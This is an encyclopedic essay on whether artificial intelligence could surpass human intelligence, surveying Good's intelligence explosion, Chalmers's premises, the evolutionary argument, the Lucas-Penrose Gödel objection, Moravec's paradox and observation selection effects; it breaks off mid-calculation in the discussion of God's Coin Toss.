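# Whether artificial intelligence could surpass human intelligence: the arguments from evolution, curiosity and accumulated quantity, and their critics

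## What it would mean for a machine to surpass human intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of engineering that builds machines to do what people do with their minds, such as playing chess, writing software or proving theorems. The question of whether such machines could surpass people is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think and hoped that they would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field. *Human-level AI* is a system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, and *superintelligence* is one that is far better than the best humans in virtually all of them.

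In December 2026, the strongest AI systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. They work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In February, before most of this had happened, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that language models already had general intelligence. Johnson, in a University of California article, describes their three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two. The mathematical results of the following months bear on the third.

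### What "surpass" can mean

*Local superiority* means that a machine is better than humans at one task or domain. A pocket calculator surpasses everyone at arithmetic, and Chen and colleagues use it as their example of superhuman ability without general intelligence, in a passage that appears in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that a program far stronger than Carlsen is not particularly difficult to write. *Overall superiority* means that one system is better than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks, so a collection of programs that each beat humans at one task would not qualify.

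Then there is the matter of which humans. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70 percent, and the leading models scored 85 to 88 percent when Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, compared them. Other tests of the period, which had AI agents carry out tasks, put the best systems at only 50 to 70 percent of human performance. Romero and colleagues want to replace such comparisons with 18 separate scales, each anchored to the population of the whole world. If a fraction *p* of all people would answer an item correctly, its difficulty is

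$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

With base *B* = 10, between 10 and 100 percent of people would get an item between levels 0 and 1 right, and between 1 and 10 percent would get an item between levels 1 and 2 right. The proposal clarifies "human level" by making it a position on a distribution. Its weak point is that nobody has tested the whole world, so the method uses a language model to extrapolate from existing samples.

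*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common name for roughly human-level AI.) This is a serious problem for any threshold in the middle of the human range. It matters less at the top, since a system that beats every individual at a task also beats the average of any sample of people.

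A machine could surpass every individual human without surpassing what humans achieve together. It might solve physics problems better than any living physicist, for example, yet add less to physics in a year than the whole profession does. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the stricter standard, which requires systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

People also disagree about what a good performance proves. Turing proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Professor Jefferson had insisted that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that anyone who held strictly to this standard could be sure of no mind except their own. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises another objection in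 the comments at Daily Nous. He argues that a big enough look-up table, which stores a reply for every possible input, could in principle handle any typed conversation, yet no one would call it intelligent. He concludes that anyone inferring intelligence from behaviour has to consider everything known about how the behaviour came about.

Maudlin is right that behaviour alone cannot define intelligence, but the objection does not affect predictions about performance. A table that returned correct proofs would return them whether or not it was intelligent. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets the issue aside by stipulating that intelligence be measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not conscious. "Surpass" in this sense means "outperform", and it leaves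 open whether the machine is conscious.

Finally, whether something is possible in principle, whether it is feasible, and whether it will happen soon are separate questions. *Inspired, but not mimicking* (Zhao, 2022) records a panel of Chinese scientists whose chair asked whether a machine that scanned every neuron in a person's brain could read off what the person knew. The neuroscientist Yong Gu thought this "possible theoretically, but impossible practically", while a colleague, Sheng He, doubted that it was possible even in theory. Predictions about machine intelligence combine claims about possibility, feasibility and timing, and can be wrong about one but right about another. According to a well-known forecast from 1965, a machine would surpass all human intellect before the year 2000. None did, which refutes the forecast but doesn't show that such a machine is impossible.

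### Intelligence, and whether it has a single scale

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared dozens of definitions by psychologists and others to find what they shared. Nearly all describe an individual who interacts with partly unknown surroundings and succeeds, to some degree, at some aim. Their own working definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It doesn't list particular faculties, so memory, planning and language count to the extent that they help an agent reach its goals, and so would abilities that no human has. The definition therefore applies to a dog or a computer program as readily as to a person. An IQ score can't be used this way because it only places someone relative to other people.

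The definition doesn't include a rule for combining performance across environments. If one system does well in the laboratory and another in the marketplace, someone must decide how much each environment counts, and Legg and Hutter call this weighting problem fundamental. Psychologists have a partial way around it for humans. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and inferred a single general factor, *g*. Rivals such as Louis Thurstone preferred several factors, and Thurstone counted seven primary abilities. A popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

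The correlations behind *g* are facts about people, however, and need not hold for machines. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, checked by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the field's standard tests, as the tests. The calculation finds the one axis along which the scores vary most and asks what share of all the variation lies along it:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

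Here each λ is the variance along one axis, and λ₁ is the largest. In human testing the share is typically 40 to 60 percent. Across four benchmarks, Krakauer found 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 percent for those from September 2024 onward, when models built for long reasoning arrived. Krakauer interprets the drop as growing specialisation, but the later group contains only four models, so this is weak evidence at best. The earlier figure also needs caution, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and that alone raises the correlations.

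*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects examples of this unevenness, in which a larger model did worse on certain benchmarks or more reasoning steps lowered accuracy. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, a recent article in *Science* proposes replacing the single scale of intelligence with an assessment of whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.

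Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is specialized in what mattered for survival rather than general, and that people cannot see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of any of these. The dispute has only a modest bearing on whether machines could surpass humans, because if humans are specialists, a machine can overtake them in every human domain without being general either.

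The dispute over whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale matters most when a machine leads humans in some domains and trails them in others, because the answer then depends on how much weight each domain gets. If the machine leads in virtually every domain, any reasonable weighting gives the same answer, so superintelligence can be defined without a universal score.

### Good's machine and Chalmers's ladder

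The forecast for the year 2000 came from the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". On the distinctions above, this is a demanding standard because the machine must far surpass the best human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

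Chalmers turned this reasoning into an argument with numbered steps. The ladder has three rungs. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. *AI+* exceeds the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person stands above a mouse. Three premises connect them:

1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
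2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. In 2010, Chalmers expected no human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

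The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Good's reasoning supports the amplification premise. Chalmers bases the extension premise on the idea that engineers can usually improve a method that already works. The equivalence premise needs separate support.

Chalmers saw that the ladder assumes a measure of intelligence, and offered a version without one. It assumes that people can build a system with more of some capacity G, such as skill at programming, than they have themselves, and that growth in G brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to build systems with more of G. It also assumes that a second capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, rises when G rises far enough, so that if G explodes, H does too. This version depends on a correlation between G and H, and Chalmers grants that a correlation found in humans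 might not carry over to machines.

### The three arguments

The *evolutionary argument* is one reason to accept the equivalence premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence of that level too, and much faster.

In the *creativity-transfer argument*, people's curiosity will drive them to give machines the ability to create as well as to carry out orders, and once machines have that ability, they will surpass the people who gave it to them.

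According to the *quantity-to-quality argument*, enough growth in quantity produces a new kind of ability. Some proponents mean growth in computation and model size. Others point to the growing number of tasks at which machines outperform people, and expect these separate advantages to add up to overall superiority.

Early forms of all three arguments appear in Turing's paper. Turing suggested that, instead of programming an adult mind, one might program a child's and then educate it. Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution: the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. Turing hoped it would be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter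 who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

The second seed is in Turing's answer to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could originate nothing and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied, among other things, that machines often took him by surprise. He barely touches on curiosity as a motive. The closest he comes is quoting the physicist Douglas Hartree, who called the possibility of a machine that thinks for itself "a stimulating and exciting question".

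For the third, Turing's 1950 paper compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, while in a pile above the critical size it keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds answer an idea with less than one new idea on average, but that a few go on to produce a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. He admitted in the paper that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and described the passage about the pile as one of two "recitations tending to produce belief". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his bolder prediction from 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

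## The argument that engineers can do what evolution did

Chalmers's equivalence premise is a prediction about engineering, and the evolutionary argument supports it with a fact about biology. The argument's success depends on how it gets from that fact to the prediction.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Moravec (1976), a roboticist then at Stanford University, made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He compared machine intelligence with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that such flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and animals show in the same way that intelligence is possible. He argued more generally that if something evolved, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task".

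The rule rests on a claim about search. Evolution and technology both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine them. Suppose a design has *n* components, with *k* options for each. Trying every combination takes *kⁿ* attempts. A designer who works in *m* equal stages, finishing one subassembly before starting the next, needs only about

$$m\,k^{n/m}$$

attempts, plus some overall planning. With two options for each of 100 components, ten stages cut the work from about 10³⁰ attempts to about 10,000. Moravec thought that living things arose in stages of this kind, from amino acids to proteins, cells and organs. Engineers face the same arithmetic, so anything that evolved must have had a manageable route leading to it.

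This is a good reason to think that a route exists, but a weaker reason to think that engineers will find it. It also depends on evolution not having simply got lucky, which the next section discusses. Engineers do have one advantage over evolution. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the AI pioneer John McCarthy's computer files about an earlier version of the essay, points out that some possible designs could never evolve. An evolving lineage has to consist of viable organisms at every step, while an engineer's machine doesn't have to work until it is finished.

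Moravec also used flight to argue that refinement can come after power. Early inventors struggled because their engines were too weak for their weight, but with enough power "a shingle will fly". He believed that the computers of his day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, that the gap could close in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow by the next decade, which did not happen. The note from McCarthy's files already warned that the AI ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power.

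More recently, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* used the analogy against people who think the brain is too complex or mysterious to match. It raises parallel objections to flying machines: nobody knows how birds soar so far without flapping or steer without crashing, and evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. People built working aeroplanes anyway, so ignorance of how nature does something isn't a sufficient reason to expect engineers to fail. But flight was picked as an example after it had succeeded. Living cells also evolved, and for more than a century after Darwin no chemist could build one from raw chemicals. An example in nature proves that something is possible, but building an artificial version may take a short time or a very long one.

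The goal of building aeroplanes was also narrower than the goal of building human-level AI. Aeroplanes fly faster and carry more than birds, but they can't land on a twig, find their own food or reproduce. People accepted this as flight because they wanted transport. Human-level AI, as defined here, has to match people in virtually all cognitive domains, which is more like building a machine that does everything a bird does.

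### The argument in premises

Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI (before long).

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, and Chalmers lists several ways to resist it. Evolution might have had help from a superintelligence or some other non-mechanical process, followed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. He still thought the argument made a prima facie case, though he admitted that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult. He repeats a remark by the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "A year spent in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God." The joke reverses the evolutionary argument, since if clever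 people can't create intelligence on purpose, it is hard to see how a blind process did so by accident.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split premise 2 into smaller steps, and found two different arguments inside it. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

- 1′. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
- 2′. If so, producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
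- 3′. If evolution can produce it without great difficulty in this sense, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely hard for engineers.
- 4′. If building it is not extremely hard, engineers will probably succeed before too long.
- 5′. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

"Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that human-level intelligence also develops on most planets with life. Premise 2′ therefore rules out the possibility that intelligence evolved on Earth through rare luck. Premise 4′, which takes the argument from "could" to "will", assumes that people keep trying. Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant this premise.

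Premise 3′ moves from biology to engineering, and they warn that it comes close to begging the question. It needs some reason to think that a few thousand researchers could manage a problem that natural selection solved with whole populations and hundreds of millions of years. The obvious reason is that researchers are clever and keep finding new tricks, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than evolution. And someone who is confident enough about researchers' cleverness doesn't need the argument from evolution at all, since such researchers could also solve problems that are extremely hard for a blind search.

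A little probability makes the difficulty clearer. Let *E* be the claim that intelligence is non-hard to evolve, and *F* the claim that it is not extremely difficult to engineer. The amount that evolution contributes to the case is the difference

$$P(F \mid E) - P(F \mid \text{not } E)$$

An optimist about engineers puts both terms near 1 and a pessimist puts both near 0, so for either of them the difference is close to zero. The argument only persuades people in between, who think engineers can solve problems that have a smooth path to the solution but not problems that lack one. It therefore depends on a view about engineers, though a reasonable and probably common one.

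The other reconstruction, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, tries to do without human ingenuity. A genetic algorithm is a program that generates many variants of a solution, scores them, and produces new variants from the best. Shulman and Bostrom keep premises 1′ and 2′ and continue:

- 3″. Before long, we will be able to run genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection carried out in our evolutionary past.
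- 4″. So before long, we will be able to produce some of evolution's results by running genetic algorithms, including systems with human-level intelligence.

This argument requires programmers only to pay for enough computation to rerun evolution, not to be cleverer than it. But a straightforward rerun would take so much computation that premise 3″ holds only if programmers find enormous shortcuts, and Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate how much those would save. The argument therefore depends on ingenuity after all, and they fall back on premises 3′ and 4′.

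### Two meanings of "mechanically"

Chalmers strengthens premise 2 by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that premise 1 becomes the claim that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously. Premise 2 is then much easier to believe, because anyone who suspects divine intervention or extraordinary luck now has to reject premise 1 instead, which makes their doubts easier to identify.

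But "mechanically" can mean that the process was *lawful*, with physical parts interacting according to physical laws and no outside help, or that it was *computable*, so that a digital computer with enough time and memory could reproduce it. Most people who accept that evolution was lawful assume that it was also computable. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have both argued that no computer program could reproduce everything a human mind can do. If they are right, evolution produced something that isn't computable, and the usual argument from biology to computer science fails.

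### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Their argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of a fixed list of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons like this:

1. Take any consistent formal system *F* that includes simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove this sentence". If *F* proved *G*, there would be a contradiction. So if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.
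2. A machine has a finite number of parts, and so a definite number of types of operation and of starting assumptions. With enough paper, someone could write out everything it does as derivations in a formal system.
3. That system has its own sentence *G*, which the machine can never produce as a truth.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the person's mind is not that machine.

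Adding *G* to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new *G*. A rule for adding such sentences endlessly doesn't help either, because a machine that includes the rule has its own *G*. Turing had objected that this is a petty triumph over one machine at a time, and that no one could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines were the same, not which were superior, and that a single difference, however trivial, was enough to show they weren't.

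Step 4 is the weak one. By following Gödel's reasoning, a person learns only that *if* the system is consistent, then *G* is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that the machine can prove this as well. Writing Con(*F*) for the statement that *F* is consistent,

$$F \vdash \mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G$$

where the symbol ⊢ means "proves". To get from there to *G* itself, the person has to know that *F* is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if human minds are such systems, they can't prove theirs either. Lucas answers that a mind can reach the conclusion informally. People reject contradictions when they notice them, whereas in standard logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence whatever. But he also recalls that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary thinking, turned out to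 be inconsistent. People may therefore trust an inconsistent system for a long time without affirming everything, simply because nobody has run into the contradiction yet.

Human mathematicians also make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was accepted until Percy Heawood found an error eleven years later. The computer scientist Drew McDermott uses this case against Penrose, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns the results mathematicians hold to be unassailably true. McDermott finds "unassailable" far too vague, which seems right, since Kempe's readers presumably thought his proof was fine. Turing had anticipated the issue in a 1947 lecture, saying that theorems like Gödel's limit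 machines that never make mistakes, and that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible.

Even if human mathematical reasoning is consistent, people might still be machines without knowing which machines they are. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that a person can construct *G* only for a system they understand, and that the system behind human mathematics might be too complicated to understand. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable.

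Penrose tried to close this gap with a new version in his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In it, a mathematician considers the possibility "I am *F*", meaning that *F* contains every method of proof open to humans. If so, *F* would have to be sound, meaning that it would prove only truths. *F′*, which is *F* with "I am *F*" added as an axiom, would also be sound. The Gödel sentence of *F′* would then be true, and *F′* could not prove it. But the mathematician has just deduced that sentence from "I am *F*", and *F′* should be able to prove whatever the mathematician can deduce from that assumption. So the mathematician cannot be *F*.

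Chalmers thinks the trouble is in the mathematician's belief in their own soundness. He tried to show that this belief alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the believer is a machine. Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction disappears if the system asserts only that particular computations will or won't run for ever. He describes an imaginary system that makes only correct assertions of this kind and can consistently regard itself as sound. That may answer the logical objection, but it doesn't show that human beings resemble the imaginary system, and their history of retracted proofs suggests they don't.

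### How selection could have produced mathematical insight

Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, takes the possibility of an unknown program in the head more seriously than the other objections, and he answers it with evolution rather than logic. He argues that the program would have to be extraordinarily sophisticated. For instance, people can see that Goodstein's theorem, a statement about whole numbers, is true, although the standard axioms of arithmetic are not strong enough to prove it. Our remote ancestors had no use for this ability, and he calls it "a total mystery" how they could have evolved a sound program for it.

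Penrose has the same problem. Early humans had no more use for a non-computable insight into Goodstein's theorem than for a computable one. His answer is that selection favoured consciousness, because understanding is useful to an animal in many ways, and that mathematical insight is a by-product. But someone who believes that the mind is computable can similarly answer that selection favoured a flexible general ability to reason, which people later applied to mathematics. Penrose could insist that a program with this ability would have to be *sound*, which natural selection is unlikely to produce. That objection only matters if human mathematical reasoning is sound, which his critics deny.

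Penrose must also explain where a non-computable faculty would come from. Known physics seems computable to him, so he looks to an undiscovered theory of what happens when a quantum system settles into one definite state. In his summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) thought the brain too "hot" to keep the delicate quantum states required for long. Later he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells, might preserve them. He concedes that standard calculations are heavily against this, though he mentions preliminary experiments in its favour. He also concedes that a little non-computable activity would be of little use to an animal unless it was coordinated across large areas of the brain. That makes it harder to explain how the faculty evolved, because natural selection builds complex organs through small changes, each of which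 usually has to be useful at the time.

Non-computable physics also might not be enough. Penrose considers machines with an "oracle", an imaginary component that answers questions no computer can answer. He finds that Gödel's reasoning applies to them too, so human insight would transcend even these machines. If the reasoning works against every definite mechanism anyone can describe, computable or not, it seems more likely to rest on a false assumption, that people can always see the truth of the next sentence, than to reveal something about computers.

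### What Gödel's theorem does and doesn't predict

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a version of the evolutionary argument would still hold. Chalmers points out that the argument does not require AI to be computational. If brains exploit some non-computable physical process, engineers could in principle build devices that exploit it too. Penrose agrees that a properly intelligent device would have to harness such physics, although he prefers not to call it a machine, and he adds that nobody at present knows enough to build one even in principle. His view therefore casts doubt on the claim that such AI will arrive before long, but not on the claim that it is possible. Lucas likewise allows that someone might one day create a mind by building a very complicated system of valves and relays, but he would deny that it was a machine, because its behaviour would no longer follow from the workings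 of its parts.

Lucas also concedes that a machine might do much better than a human mind "in nearly all respects" and still be unable to assert its own Gödel sentence. Since superintelligence requires superiority only in virtually all domains, a machine could be superintelligent even if Lucas's conclusion is correct.

This claim about what is possible in principle is different from a prediction that computers will never do creative mathematics. Gödel's theorem doesn't support that prediction. It shows that a given system cannot prove certain sentences, but it has no bearing on how good a machine will be at finding proofs that do exist. A proof written in a form that a computer can check is a derivation in a formal system, so a computer could in principle find it by going through all possible derivations in order of length. The obstacle is efficiency, because the search could take far too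 long. AI systems have now solved some famous open problems, so the prediction has failed. This doesn't weaken Lucas's argument, because he never ruled out computers doing creative mathematics.

Penrose went further than Lucas and made some testable claims. He held that a computer could never properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness. In 1990 he guessed that no computer of the usual kind would properly pass the Turing test, which for him involved extensive questioning, in the foreseeable future. He admitted being vague about what would count. Still, language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject by computation alone, so the outward signs are at least much easier to simulate than he expected.

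### Building something without a model of it

Another objection accepts that the mind is lawful but disputes that engineers can therefore do what evolution did. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make it in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue, roughly, that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically with enough accuracy to reproduce its behaviour on a computer. They conclude that, since whatever runs on a computer is a mathematical model, no computer will have human-level intelligence.

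They distinguish complex systems from complicated ones. A jet engine is complicated, but its parts and their interactions stay the same, so engineers can write equations for it. Energy constantly flows through a complex system, new kinds of elements and interactions appear in it, and the same element behaves differently in different contexts. Data from the system's past are therefore not a fair sample of its future, so a model that fits the old data may fail on the new. Weather forecasts have some of these problems, and conversations have more because either speaker can change the subject or purpose at any moment.

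The obvious reply is that evolution had no model of the brain either. Natural selection produced brains only by favoring organisms that survived and reproduced. Machine learning is similar in this respect. Engineers choose a network, training data and a way to score the results, and a training procedure then adjusts the network until the scores improve. They don't need to understand the brain, and often they don't understand the finished network very well.

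Landgrebe and Smith's supporters answer that a trained network is still a mathematical function fitted to past data, whatever its makers do or don't understand. Evolution, they say, never had to represent an organism as a function, because it worked with real matter in the real world. This distinction is fair, but it shows only that trained networks might fail when circumstances change. Finding out how badly they fail requires testing them.

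The phrase "reproduce its behaviour" is also ambiguous. Penrose, a critic of the idea of machine minds, distinguishes two aims in simulating chaotic systems such as the weather. Tiny errors ruin a simulation meant to predict what the weather will actually do next month, but they may not matter if the aim is to produce weather that *could* happen. Similarly, an AI has to say something that an intelligent person could have said, or something better, rather than predict what a particular person will say next, so it needs no accurate model of anyone's brain.

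Landgrebe and Smith applied their argument to language and concluded that machines would not master human conversation. The success of language models since then counts heavily against that conclusion. It doesn't refute every version of their claim, since a defender can always define "mastery" to include whatever machines still get wrong, but anyone who claims to prove that something is impossible should specify in advance what machines will fail to do.

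Language models also complicate the evolutionary argument. They learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the recorded results of human thought, which evolution and culture had already produced. Engineers therefore didn't have to repeat what evolution did, or even find a substitute for all of it. This makes human-level AI look more feasible, but the success of these models is only weak evidence about premise 3′, since engineers built them without solving the problem that evolution solved.

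### Which abilities should come last

If evolution is a guide to difficulty, it should also indicate which abilities are hardest. Moravec noted in 1976 that computers did worst at what people do most naturally, "such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning". By then a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could do algebra and calculus better in many ways than most experienced people, and chess programs played at a good amateur level. But machine vision could do little more than tell whether a screw was on the end of a shaft. Moravec's best-known statement of the contrast, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), is that it is comparatively easy to get a computer to do well on intelligence tests and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called *Moravec's paradox*.

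Moravec's explanation is that hundreds of millions of years of selection have refined seeing and moving so well that they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and clumsy. In a chronology he drew up in 1976, the first neurons appear about a billion years ago and tool use about ten million years ago, so tools belong to the last one percent of the history of nervous systems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), noting that vertebrates go back some 550 million years and writing less than 5,000 years. He concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and react to its surroundings.

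The claim about perception and movement is true only of the period after nervous systems appeared. According to the note from McCarthy's files, evolution apparently spent most of its time at "the lower levels", perhaps even on single cells before the invention of sex. Most of its time therefore went on chemistry, which engineers can skip because they have factories and electricity. A long time also doesn't always mean a hard problem. Selection may have produced little abstract reasoning for hundreds of millions of years because such reasoning was of little use to animals such as fish.

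Moravec's paradox was accurate as a forecast at first, and less so later. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could tidy a kitchen. But by the mid-2010s programs could recognise objects in photographs about as accurately as people on a standard test, about a decade before they could do research-level mathematics. Calculation and search within fixed rules came early, but open-ended reasoning, supposedly evolution's latest and simplest addition, came after image recognition. This order fits one of Moravec's own suggestions, that slow computers were the main obstacle to machine vision, better than it fits the idea that abilities which evolved earlier are harder to engineer.

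Brooks's stronger claim, that reason depends on a foundation of bodily skill, has held up less well. Programs with no body now prove theorems, though they learned from text written by people with bodies and may have acquired the foundation that way. Either way, engineers did not have to build abilities in the order they evolved. Human-level AI also needs the abilities that people use without noticing, and the paradox remains a useful warning against assuming that a machine that does something intellectually impressive can already do everything humans find easier.

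### What follows if the argument is sound

If evolution wasn't lucky, premise 3′ is true, and nothing in the human mind is beyond engineering, then human-level AI is feasible. The argument doesn't give a date, however. Chalmers allowed centuries for "before long" out of caution and did not derive the figure from biology. Moravec accepted the same analogy but added an estimate of how fast computers would improve, which led him to expect human equivalence perhaps within a decade or so. His timing was wrong, but that doesn't undermine the claim that intelligence can be engineered.

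The argument also does not show that machines will exceed us. Moravec noted that aeroplanes far surpassed biological flight within a few decades of the first successes, but birds had shown only that flying as well as a bird was possible. Human beings are likewise evidence only that human-level intelligence is possible, and evolution on Earth has produced no example of anything far above it.

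## Whether human evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce

Premise 2′ of the evolutionary argument is that it wasn't very hard for evolution to produce human beings. This seems to follow from the fact that evolution did produce them on the only planet whose history anyone knows in detail. But nobody could have discovered anything else, because a planet where evolution never produced intelligence has no one to notice. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because observers only see situations that contain observers.

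Shulman and Bostrom set out the problem with two scenarios. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, as in premise 2′, most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. In *Hard Intelligence*, there is no smooth path to human-level brains, workable designs are rare, and evolution produces one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so under Hard Intelligence nobody should expect even one success within it. But the whole universe may be far larger, and any civilisation that did evolve would find that evolution had produced it. Evolved civilisations make this observation in both scenarios, so they cannot use it to tell which one they live in.

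In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. People in a world without sonar could still ask how hard it is to evolve. If it were extraordinarily hard, we would expect to live in such a world, so the existence of sonar is good evidence that it isn't that hard. The same inference fails for intelligence, because nobody could ask the question in a world without it.

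The objection removes one piece of evidence for premise 2′, but it does not show that intelligence was hard to evolve. Some philosophers deny that it removes the evidence at all, because they disagree about what a person can conclude from their own existence.

### God's Coin Toss

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should think of yourself as someone picked at random from your reference class, a chosen group of observers such as humans or intelligent beings. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also a reason, other things equal, to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do.

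Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a story they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The people know all this but can't see or talk to one another. You are one of them, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

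Start with the SSA alone. Before you learn your room number, heads has a probability of 1/2, because everyone finds themselves in a room either way. Then you learn that you are in the first ten. On heads, everyone is in those rooms, while on tails only 10 people in 1,000 are. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{first ten}) = \frac{\frac12 \times 1}{\frac12 \times 1 + \frac12 \times \frac{1}{100}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

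With the SIA, you start somewhere else. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you learn your room number you consider it a hundred times as likely, which gives heads 1/101 and tails 100/101. The room number then favours heads by the same factor of a hundred:

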